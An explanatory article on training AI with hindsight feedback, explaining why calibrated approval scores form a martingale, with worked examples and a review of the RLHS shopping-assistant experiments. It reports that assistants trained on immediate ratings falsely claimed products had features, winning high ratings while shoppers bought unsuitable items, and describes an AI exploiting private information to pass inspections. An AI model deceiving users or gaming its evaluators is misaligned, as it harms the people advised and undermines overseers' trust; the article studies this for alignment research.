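# Judging AI actions in hindsight: later approval as a better-informed estimate of value

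## What is hindsight evaluation, and what makes a series of judgments a martingale?

Hindsight evaluation is a way of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system in which an evaluator scores each action after seeing some of its consequences. More commonly, the evaluator scores the action immediately, based on a prediction of its consequences. The later score rests on more evidence, but if the evaluator reasons well, both scores estimate how good the action's consequences really are. As evidence accumulates, such estimates form what probability theory calls a martingale, a series whose next value, given the present evidence, equals the present value on average.

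The scores matter because they are used to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a training program lets an AI system act and gives each action a number called the reward. It then adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which the system chooses actions, so that highly rewarded kinds of action become more frequent. A few lines of code can compute the reward for a game of chess, but nobody has a formula for advice, repairs or research, so developers use a rating from an evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model. This rating is called an approval score. The training program receives no other measure of how good an action was, so if evaluators give high scores to actions that merely look good, the system learns to take such actions more often.

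Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that this method relies mostly on immediate assessments of single interactions. These assessments are foresight evaluations. For example, a shopper who has just received advice about a television rates the advice before the television arrives. In a hindsight evaluation, the shopper would rate the advice after watching the television for a few weeks.

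Liang and colleagues put the distinction in symbols. Suppose the conversation ends at time k and the user then acts for N further steps. The user's utility is

U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t), summed over t from k to k + N,

where s_t is the state of the world, a_t is the user's action, r is the reward that the user's own preferences attach to the pair, and γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The foresight value is the average of U under the beliefs that the user holds when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the average of the same U, with the state of the world drawn from a model that the conversation has not touched. Only the source of the beliefs differs. But the AI's own words help to form the user's beliefs, so flattering words about the television can raise the foresight value and leave the television exactly as it was. Liang and colleagues simulate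 the consequences, which spares everyone the wait. In the plainer case the evaluator does wait, and the world supplies the outcome.

### Where the idea comes from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano included hindsight among an evaluator's tools in a 2014 proposal, available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website for explanatory essays). Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever best achieves its own objective. He prefers approval mainly because mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, but he does not pursue a wrong goal with all his ability.

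Christiano acknowledges a drawback of the proposal. Arthur makes only decisions that look good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how good those decisions can be. In chess, Arthur would play moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Much of the essay is therefore about making Hugh a better judge than an ordinary person. Hugh may use powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and "the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight would help in chess because recognising a blunder after watching the next twenty moves takes far less skill than foreseeing those moves.

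In most of the essay the rating is hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. In one version of the design, which is closer to real training, Arthur learns what approval means from examples, and Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including long after Arthur took it. Arthur then learns to predict whatever rating Hugh will enter retroactively. Developers who want approval that doesn't depend on later events can instead have the overseer approve actions in advance, an approach that David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses in an interview with Filan (2025).

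### Judging the outcome and judging the choice

An evaluator looking back on an action can judge how well things turned out or whether the choice was sensible given the information available at the time. These judgments often differ, and training on a score that confuses them can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to all others. Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. This is reckless even though Hugh is well informed and honest, because his ratings show which action was best but not by how much.

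Hugh can repair this in two ways, and the essay suggests he should probably use both. He can rate the choice, giving 1 to the action that was best *ex ante*, before anyone knew how things would go. Or he can rate the outcome in proportion to how good or bad it is, with a very low score for driving onto a bridge that collapses and a small penalty for needless caution. For example, if a safe crossing scores 1, stopping scores 0.9 and a collapse scores −100, then driving averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. This is less than the 0.9 for stopping, so Arthur stops.

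To rate the choice, Hugh has to reconstruct what Arthur had to go on, which may be difficult. He can rate the outcome without doing this. A reckless crossing that succeeds then gets full marks, but occasional collapses make recklessness a losing strategy on average. The weakness is that a run of crossings may not include a collapse. For a run of 100, the chance of this is about 37%, and the reckless driver then has a perfect record.

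The martingale property applies to ratings of outcomes. When an evaluator gives a failed repair a low score in hindsight, they are estimating how good the consequences were, not judging whether the repairer was foolish to try.

### From evidence to a martingale

Some definitions make this precise. Write U for the true value of an action: how good its consequences really are, by the standard that the developers want the training to serve. The evidence at time t is everything the evaluator has observed by then, on the understanding that the evaluator never forgets any of it. The conditional expectation of U is the average of U over all the cases that share the same evidence. Call it M_t:

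M_t = E[U | evidence at t].

An evaluator who always gives M_t as the approval score is calibrated. For example, among all the cases the evaluator scores at 0.7 on some body of evidence, the true value averages 0.7.

Suppose an AI system repairs a pump. The repair is sound with probability 0.6, in which case U = 1. Otherwise it is unsound and U = 0. At six months an inspector checks the pump and reports "good" for 90% of sound repairs and 30% of unsound ones. After five years of service, everybody knows whether the repair was sound. On the day of the repair, the evaluator has only the general record, so the score is 0.6. Counting 1,000 such repairs is the easiest way to see what happens at six months.

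| | Report is "good" | Report is "bad" | All repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (U = 1) | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Unsound (U = 0) | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |
| Share that is sound | 0.818 | 0.176 | 0.6 |

The bottom row shows the evaluator's scores. A "good" report, which has probability 0.66, raises the score from 0.6 to 540/660, or 0.818. A "bad" report, which has probability 0.34, lowers it to 60/340, or 0.176. The average of the two new scores, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.66 × 0.818 + 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6, which equals the starting score.

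The same thing happens at five years. Of the 660 pumps with a "good" report, 540 turn out to be sound and their scores go to 1, while the other 120 go to 0, so the group's average stays at 0.818. Of the 340 pumps with a "bad" report, 60 go to 1 and 280 go to 0, so their average stays at 0.176.

None of this depends on the particular numbers. The six-month report splits one pile of 1,000 repairs into two smaller piles. If one takes the average of each small pile and then averages those, counting each pile by its size, one must get back the average of the whole. Mathematicians call this the tower property. For a quantity with a finite average, and for evidence that only ever grows, *Properties of the Conditional Expectation*, a university handout, states it in a form that fits scores at successive dates. With s later than t, it reads

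E[ M_s | evidence at t ] = E[U | evidence at t] = M_t.

The left-hand side is the score the evaluator should expect to give later, and the right-hand side is the score now. The two sides are equal, so the scores are by definition a martingale. This kind of martingale, in which each value is the best current estimate of one fixed quantity, is called a Doob martingale, after the mathematician Joseph Doob.

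The scores may not form a martingale if the evaluator forgets evidence. Suppose the evaluator scores a pump at 0.818 because of a "good" report, then loses the report and forgets it. With only the general record left, the score returns to 0.6, and anyone who knew the report would go missing could have predicted the fall. Each later pile must be part of the earlier one, and losing the report breaks that condition.

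The result also makes sense without algebra. An evaluator who expects, on average, to think better of a repair in six months already has a reason to think better of it now, and should raise the score today. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) builds on this intuition, arguing that merely contemplating what future data might show adds no information and so should not change present beliefs. The paper quotes Doob, who in 1971 compared learning to gambling at even odds: "the game man plays with nature as he learns more and more is fair."

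A fair game need not be symmetrical. In the pump example the score goes up about two times in three, so an evaluator who bet on "up" would usually win, but the rises are smaller than the falls. A rise of 0.218 with probability 0.66 adds 0.144 to the average change, and a fall of 0.424 with probability 0.34 subtracts the same amount. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Vladimir_Nesov, Ruby and colleagues, AI Alignment Forum) describes this balance as a law about both the direction and the size of a change of mind, in which a likely piece of weak evidence on one side offsets an unlikely piece of strong evidence on the other.

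Metodiev and colleagues give a more lopsided example. An analyst is comparing two accounts of a process that yields successes and failures. In the first, the chance of success is exactly one half; in the second, it could be anything between 0 and 1. The analyst starts with even odds, sees five successes in a row, and now gives the second account a probability of 0.84. A sixth success has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that figure by only 0.06. A failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it by 0.24. So the analyst can predict the direction of the next revision with fair confidence, but the expected revision is still zero, which is the sense in which a good evaluator's revisions are unpredictable.

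The average is also the evaluator's own, taken over everything that the evaluator's evidence leaves possible. Someone who already knows that the pump is unsound expects the score to fall. Any benefit from waiting comes from this drift towards the truth, which *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* works out for a loaded die.

Christiano makes a similar point about evidence in a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, in which an AI system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The essay argues that to reward the right choice, the evaluator needs to know everything the system knows but doesn't need to know more. If the evaluator has at least as much evidence and thinks for at least as long, predicting the evaluator's verdict is as good as predicting where the diamond is. This is the tower property again, with the AI's evidence as the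 earlier evidence and the evaluator's as the later. As long as the evaluator's evidence eventually includes everything the AI had when it acted, the AI's best forecast of a calibrated score equals its best forecast of U, so the AI would choose the same actions using either forecast.

A series of scores can be a martingale without reflecting good judgment. An evaluator who scores every pump at 0.9 and never changes the score produces a martingale, since the next value always equals the present one. The pump scores in the earlier example are right because they meet a stronger condition, matching the true share of sound repairs within every pile, however one sorts the evidence. Metodiev and colleagues prove that only one way of responding to the full data agrees with the correct probabilities for every possible event, apart from differences on events of probability zero. It is Bayes' rule, the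 standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Predictable drift in the scores is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than its absence is of good judgment.

### What the argument assumes

We can treat later approval as a better-informed estimate of the same value only if we assume that the evaluator is calibrated, the standard stays fixed, and somebody eventually sees the outcome.

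To be calibrated, the evaluator needs the right starting score (0.6) and the right reliability for the inspector (90% and 30%). If the evaluator instead treats every "good" report as proof and moves the score to 1, the average score at six months is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.72, so on the day of the repair anybody could have predicted an average rise of 0.12. The evaluator must also allow for how the evidence came about, because the 30% describes unsound repairs that nobody has made to look sound for the inspection.

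The standard is the reward function the evaluator uses to turn outcomes into scores, and it has to be the same in year five as on the day of the repair. If the pump's owner starts to care mainly about electricity bills in the meantime, the score will change even though nobody has learned anything new about whether the repair was sound. Christiano's Arbital essay on approval-directed agents describes a version of this problem. It warns that an overseer who thinks for a very long time may end up with different priorities, and suggests asking only what the overseer would say after a few hours under normal conditions. That is sensible for a hypothetical rating, but it is little help to an evaluator who has to wait five years to see how the pump performs.

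The scores would still form a martingale if nobody ever observed the outcome. If the plant closes in the third year and nobody ever opens the pump, 0.818 is still the right score for a repair with a "good" report. But the series then ends at 0.818 instead of 1 or 0, so nobody can compare the evaluator's scores with the truth. The inspector's 90% and 30% also depend on known outcomes, since somebody must have worked them out from pumps whose fate became known.

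## What does waiting for evidence gain?

Waiting does not change which action training favours if the evaluator is calibrated and already knows, when the AI acts, everything the AI's choice depends on. It can if the AI knows something the evaluator doesn't, or if the evaluator's predictions are wrong. The tower property explains why.

### When the AI knows no more than the evaluator

Suppose the AI can fix a leaking pump by replacing the seal or by patching it. In past repairs, 60% of replacements and 45% of patches were sound, and neither the AI nor the evaluator has any other evidence. On the day of the repair, a calibrated evaluator therefore scores a replacement 0.6 and a patch 0.45.

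Each pump's score will change when the six-month report arrives and again at five years, but by the tower property the average stays at 0.45 for patches and 0.6 for replacements. Replacements therefore lead by 0.15 at every date, so training favours them whether the scores arrive immediately or after five years.

In symbols, let I be the information that the AI's choice depends on, and let a be the action it takes. If the evaluator's evidence includes I and a from the start, then at every date t

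E[ M_t | I, a ] = E[ U | I, a ].

The right-hand side doesn't include a date, so an action's expected score can't depend on when the evaluator gives it. Later scores contain more information about each pump, but here the extra information only adds variance to the reward.

### When the AI has private information

Now suppose the AI can tell whether its repair is sound, because a sensor on its gripper records whether the seal sat properly. The evaluator doesn't see this reading and gives every repair 0.6 on the day. Sound and unsound repairs earn the same reward, so training doesn't tend to make sound ones more common.

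A sound repair gets a "good" six-month report 90% of the time, so its expected score at that point is 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.176 = 0.754. An unsound repair gets one 30% of the time, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.818 + 0.7 × 0.176 = 0.369. The gap between them has grown from 0 to 0.385, and at five years it reaches 1, the real difference in value. The evaluator's expected score is still 0.6 × 0.754 + 0.4 × 0.369 = 0.6, so the scores are a martingale for the evaluator, but not for the AI, which has the sensor reading.

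This matters most when the AI has to choose between actions. Suppose a pump leaks because of a bad seal in 70% of cases and a bad bearing in the other 30%, and a repair is sound only if it replaces the faulty part. The AI has a vibration reading that shows which part is faulty. The evaluator knows only the percentages and, early in training, has no reason to think that the AI's choice of part reveals anything. When the bearing is at fault, the two repairs have these expected scores:

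| Time of scoring | New seal (wrong part) | New bearing (right part) |
|---|---|---|
| Day of repair | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Six months | 0.438 | 0.512 |
| Five years | 0 | 1 |

An AI trained on same-day scores learns to ignore its reading and always replace the seal, so 30% of its repairs fail. With the six-month report, the right repair is narrowly ahead. This result depends on the quality of the inspection, because waiting helps only as far as the new evidence bears on what the AI knew. If the inspector passed half of all unsound repairs instead of 30%, the new seal would still be ahead, 0.563 to 0.400.

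Economists have found the same pressure in models of people. Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, show that managers who care about the current share price may make the choice investors expect, even when their own information favors a different one. Prat (2005), in *The wrong kind of transparency*, distinguishes between observing what an expert does and observing the consequences. In the model, an expert whose actions are visible has an incentive to disregard useful private signals and act as people expect an able expert to act. A same-day evaluator likewise sees the action but none of its consequences. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies RLHF with a human who observes only part of what happens, and distinguishes training methods that ignore this limitation from methods that model it.

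However, a calibrated evaluator has to raise its starting estimate as the AI improves, which weakens the six-month reward for care. Suppose training raises the share of sound repairs from 60% to 95%. The evaluator now starts from 0.95, and a "bad" report lowers the score only to 0.731, since most pumps with bad reports are now sound. The six-month gap between the scores of sound and unsound repairs shrinks from 0.385 to 0.151, while the five-year gap stays at 1 however reliable the AI becomes.

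### When the evaluator's predictions are wrong

Waiting can also help when the AI has no private information. In the earlier choice between replacing and patching, the true share of sound patches is still 45%. If the evaluator wrongly believes it is 70%, patches now get a higher same-day score than replacements, 0.7 to 0.6.

At six months, patches get fewer "good" reports than the evaluator expected, and their average score falls to 0.606. This is still slightly above the 0.6 for replacements, so training continues to favour patches, the worse repair. The average for patches doesn't reach 0.45 until five years, when the evaluator no longer has to predict anything.

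### How much error waiting removes

The law of total variance measures how much more accurate the scores become. It divides the variance of U, which is its average squared distance from its mean, into two parts:

Var(U) = E[ Var(U | evidence at t) ] + Var(M_t).

The first part is the average uncertainty that remains after the evaluator has seen the evidence. For a calibrated evaluator, it is also the mean squared error of the score. The second part is how much the scores vary from pump to pump. The two parts have a fixed sum, so when the variation in scores increases, the error falls by the same amount.

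For the original repairs, 60% of which are sound, the variance of U is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At six months, the remaining variance is 0.818 × 0.182 = 0.149 among pumps with a "good" report and 0.176 × 0.824 = 0.145 among those with a "bad" one. The average, weighted by the share of pumps with each report (0.66 and 0.34), is 0.148.

| Time of scoring | Mean squared error | Variance of scores | Score gap, sound minus unsound |
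|---|---|---|---|
| Day of repair | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Six months | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.385 |
| Five years | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

The last column is the variance of the scores divided by 0.24, the original variance. Whenever U can take only two values, the gap in expected score equals the share of the original variance that the evidence has removed. So if the AI knows whether its repair is sound, the inspection provides 38.5% of the incentive that the full outcome would.

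But lower error does not by itself improve training. The errors in the table are the same whether or not the AI has a sensor on its gripper. Without the sensor, the AI can't tell its sound repairs from its unsound ones, so more accurate scores for individual pumps don't help it choose better.

Liang and colleagues prove a related result for their simulated hindsight. As the evaluator sees more steps, N, the estimated difference in utility between any two policies approaches the true difference exponentially fast. They then consider an evaluator who compares two outcomes and is more likely to pick the better one when the difference is large. With enough hindsight, this evaluator's choices come arbitrarily close, in probability, to those of someone who sees the whole future.

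The error from unseen consequences can shrink exponentially as the evaluator waits, at a rate that depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9 per month, a failure after five years has a weight of 0.9^60, or about 0.002, so missing it hardly matters. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.55, and an evaluator who stops at six months can miss most of the action's discounted value.

### Picking the action with the highest score

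Training searches for high scores, which is a problem if the scores contain random error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error is large and positive, and picking the highest estimate selects for both.

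*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for a case where every option is worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages about 0.85 and the highest of thirty about 2, so choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to an average disappointment of that size. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value. This pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures in their original paper.

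None of this happens if the scores are conditional expectations. Suppose the true values and the errors both follow bell curves centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three raw estimates then averages 1.20, but the option with that estimate is worth only 0.60 on average. A calibrated evaluator knows that half of the variance in the estimates is error, so they halve each estimate before using it as a score. The highest score then averages 0.60, the same as the average value of the option.

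The general proof takes one step. If the choice depends only on the evidence, then learning which option scored highest adds nothing to the evidence, and the expected value of that option is still its score. A conditional expectation is right on average among options with the same evidence, which is what the chooser has, whereas a raw estimate is right on average among options with the same true value. The tower property never applied to raw estimates, so the curse doesn't violate it, though a reader commenting on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, reports having been confused for a long time because it seemed to.

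Halving every estimate corrects the forecast but doesn't change which option ranks first. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. One box is marked 50, and that estimate has no error. The estimates on the other nine have large errors, and the highest is 60, though each of those boxes holds 45. A chooser who allows for the errors takes the box marked 50.

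This protection fails if the evaluator starts with wrong beliefs about how values and errors are distributed, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. The paper also says that people's beliefs will probably be too vague to remove all of the bias. The protection also fails when the AI's choice depends on information the evaluator doesn't have. If the AI knows which unsound repairs this inspector tends to miss, it can pick the ones that will score too high, and the evaluator's evidence won't show that it did so.

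### Why free evidence helps a decision-maker

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that someone facing a decision should expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence first. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

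Suppose a plant manager must decide whether to keep or retire a repaired pump. Keeping a sound pump gains 1, keeping an unsound one loses 2, and retiring either gives 0. Without a report, keeping the pump has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the manager retires every pump and gets 0. With the six-month report, the manager can keep the pumps that pass and retire the rest. Of every 1,000 pumps, the manager then keeps 540 sound ones and 120 unsound ones, for an average gain of 0.54 − 0.24 = 0.30 per pump.

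Good's proof generalises this. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the evidence turns out to be k. Then

Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k).

On the left, the decision-maker picks the best act for each result, while on the right they must pick one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed decision-maker can still choose the same act every time. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the evidence shows. For example, if keeping an unsound pump lost only 0.1, the manager would keep every pump and the report would be worth nothing.

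Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, examine what the proof assumes. The evidence must cost nothing in money, time or lost opportunities. Looking must not affect anything on which the success of the available acts depends. The decision-maker must maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, and learn exactly one of a set of answers that exclude one another. The proof is valid, but several of these assumptions can fail:

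- Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand and sixty possible positions, which a viewer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the viewer's evidence is "52, 53 or 54". Two of these are even, so the viewer leans towards "even" and is wrong. The same thing happens at every position, so someone who plans to bet on odd or even does better not to look. The theorem does not apply because the possible answers overlap.
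- In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography can find out who the villain is before choosing between them. This would spoil the novel. Similarly, an inspector who opens a pump may damage the seal.
- *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities, given the plausible existing rules for how such people should decide.

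Good's theorem applies only indirectly to hindsight evaluation, because the evidence arrives too late to improve the AI's action. It can still help developers make a better decision about which behaviour to reinforce. The theorem also assumes that getting the evidence has no downside, which isn't true if it takes five years to arrive. It therefore supports using any late evidence that is available, but it does not show that the evidence is worth waiting for.

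David Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every possible decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) considers finitely many states of the world and losses that depend only on the state and the act. One experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker can use the first to achieve any pattern of expected losses achievable with the second. Blackwell proves that this holds whenever one can reproduce the second experiment's results by adding random noise to those of the first, or by discarding part of them. He also proves the converse for two states, such as sound and unsound. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extends the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

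An evaluator who never forgets meets this condition, because at five years they can recover their six-month evidence by ignoring everything that came after it. The later evidence is therefore at least as good for every decision, including what score to give. The 1951 paper also connects this to the martingale property. One experiment can reproduce another in this way exactly when the better-informed estimates average out to the less-informed ones. The better experiment also produces more widely spread estimates and leaves less uncertainty on average, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. The variance table shows the same pattern.

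Two separate inspections may have no overall ranking, because each can be better for a different decision. Suppose a stricter inspector passes only 60% of sound pumps but just 5% of unsound ones. A pass from this inspector raises the score from 0.6 to 0.947, and a fail lowers it to 0.387. A pass from the original inspector raises it to 0.818, and a fail lowers it to 0.176. A hospital that accepts only pumps with at least a 90% chance of being sound needs the stricter inspector. A plant that scraps pumps with less than a 20% chance needs the original one. So a new evaluator who takes over after five years and has never seen the earlier report does not necessarily have better evidence.

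### When maximising the score maximises true value

Let S be the score used in training and U the true value. For an AI with information I, the error in the expected score of action a is E[U − S | I, a]. If this error is the same for every action open to the AI, differences in expected score equal differences in expected true value, so the action with the highest expected score is the best one. For example, an evaluator who marks every repair 0.1 too low does no harm, but marking only careful repairs 0.1 too low may teach the AI to be careless.

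The best action can still rank first when the errors are unequal, as in the bearing example at six months, but this isn't guaranteed. The errors are equal if all of the following conditions hold.

| Condition | Does waiting relax it? |
|---|---|
| The evaluator knows the private information behind the AI's choice, or sees the true value directly | Yes, as far as the later evidence reveals either |
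| The evaluator correctly predicts, on average, any consequences that have not yet appeared | Yes, because there is less left to predict |
| The evaluator allows for how the evidence came about, including anything the AI did to shape it | No |
| The standard is the same at scoring as it was at the time of the action | No, and a longer wait gives it more time to change |
| The score reflects this action's consequences, separated from those of other actions | No, and more actions intervene as time passes |
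| Every action gets a score, or the missing scores do not favour one action over another | No, and a longer wait may lose more outcomes |

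## What have experiments with hindsight feedback found?

In the main experiment on hindsight feedback, by Liang and colleagues, shoppers made better purchases with an assistant trained on hindsight than with one trained on immediate ratings. They liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. The experiment used imaginary products and simulated training. A few other studies follow people who use AI for their own purposes, but none trains an assistant on what those people say later.

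### Simulating the consequences

Collecting real hindsight feedback would mean letting people act on bad advice, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After a conversation, a shopper decides what to buy, a language model serving as a world model simulates how the purchase turns out, and an evaluator who has seen the outcome judges the conversation.

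The world model's prompt leaves out the conversation. Suppose the assistant falsely tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, which raises the foresight value. If the prompt included this claim, the world model might treat it as true and simulate a satisfied owner. Without the claim, the world model describes the television the same way whether or not the assistant lied. The lie can then affect the outcome only by changing what the shopper buys, and a shopper who buys the wrong television won't be happy with it.

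The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, since nothing the assistant says can change the world model's errors. But those errors can still distort training if they are larger for some recommendations than for others. For example, if the world model overrates one brand, the assistant gets more reward for steering shoppers towards that brand.

### Results with simulated customers

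Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, the outcomes and the judge. In each conversation, the customer needed a particular feature and could choose one of three options or none. Only the assistant could look up each option's price and eight features.

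The true utility of a conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, one shopper needed 8K resolution, and the two televisions known to have it cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the other would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

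The judge produced training data by picking the more satisfying conversation from each pair. For ordinary training it saw only the conversations, and for hindsight training it also saw how the purchases turned out. Most of the experiments used "partial hindsight", which covers the item the customer bought but not the ones they passed over. Each advice task had 10,000 training comparisons.

Two algorithms used the comparisons to train the assistant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant directly from the recorded comparisons. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate model to predict the judge's preferences, then has the assistant write new responses and rewards it according to those predictions. The results below are for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

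| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but harmful advice. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something without the feature they needed. In the 8K example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended a third television for $1,010. It claimed the television was 8K, although the shop's data didn't specify the resolution, and the shopper bought it.

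PPO did significantly more damage than DPO when the feedback was immediate. This may be because PPO keeps generating new responses, giving it more chances to find ones that please the judge for the wrong reasons. With hindsight, the two algorithms reached the same utility. The last row shows that hindsight from a weaker world model still helps. Utility stayed positive with Llama-2-7B, which simulates outcomes less accurately than the 70B model.

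The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. The shopping assistants also behaved differently on tests unrelated to shopping. TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests, includes requests for private email addresses. Llama-3-8B refused 62% of these before the shopping training, 58% after ordinary training and 71% after hindsight training. Its average accuracy on questions designed to reveal fabrication was 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

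These results all depend on whether the simulated judge resembles a person. Liang and colleagues checked this by asking 30 people to judge each of ten pairs of conversations, and the majority agreed with the model every time. This is encouraging, but it could plausibly occur even if the true rate of agreement were 80% or 90%. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) reports that language models are limited in how well they predict students' ratings of feedback, both for groups and for individual students.

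An assistant trained on partial hindsight could also give poor advice and still get good ratings. One simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but the assistant said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. By the formula above, the purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81. The judge can't penalise the missing 0.19, because the outcome of buying one dishwasher doesn't show the price of another. The AI therefore still knows something the evaluator doesn't, even after the evaluator has seen the consequences. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the judge gets the full set of information, and found that ratings followed true utility more closely. An evaluator who waits for real consequences will rarely have that much information.

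### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with Llama-3-8B assistants trained with DPO. Each person received one of ten shopping scenarios and, at random, one of the two assistants. They could ask about the required feature or the price, read the assistant's prepared answers, and then buy an item or leave. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the item met their requirement, while people who had bought nothing learned nothing new. Everyone then rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which was the measure of regret.

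| Average result | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Change in rating | −1.09 | +0.02 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An evaluator with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. The difference in true utility is large and very unlikely to be due to chance variation between shoppers (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). But the answers came from only ten scenarios, so the study gives weaker evidence about how much the result would vary with other products and questions.

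The two ratings also provide a simple martingale test, which checks whether the average change between them is zero. Under ordinary training, ratings fell by 1.09 on average once people knew the outcome. Anyone who had seen results from earlier shoppers could have predicted this fall, so the ratings were not a martingale. Under hindsight training, the average change was close to zero (p = 0.90).

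The two groups differed in whether their assistant was trustworthy, so the second group weren't necessarily better judges. Shoppers were assigned to assistants at random, and both groups started out about equally satisfied. A calibrated shopper who knew how the first assistant had been trained would have discounted its claims and rated it about 2.65 straight away. The same trusting shoppers can therefore look calibrated with one AI system and badly miscalibrated with another.

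The test is also weak. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent samples of 100, the 95% interval for the change under hindsight training runs from about −0.28 to +0.32, so the test could have missed a modest drift. An average change of zero is also necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. If people who first gave a 5 tended to lower their ratings and people who first gave a 2 tended to raise theirs, the average could stay the same even though the revisions were predictable. Finally, the participants were rating their satisfaction with a service, which isn't quite the same as estimating U.

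The setting also favoured hindsight. The median participant finished in just under five minutes. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the product, and each person received a requirement they could check with one fact. The evaluator's standard had no time to change, and no other decisions affected the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer, multi-stage processes.

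### How far ahead the evaluator has to see

The error from stopping after N steps shrinks exponentially as N grows, and Liang and colleagues also give a limit on its size. At each later step t, the rewards under two policies can differ by at most r_max − r_min, the gap between the best and worst possible reward, and discounting multiplies that difference by γ^t. Adding up everything from step N + 1 onwards gives the largest possible error in the comparison:

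γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, two policies can differ by at most 20 in total value. The error is at most 2.2 if the evaluator sees 20 steps and 0.09 if they see 50. With γ = 0.99, the evaluator has to see about 450 steps to bring the limit down to 2.2.

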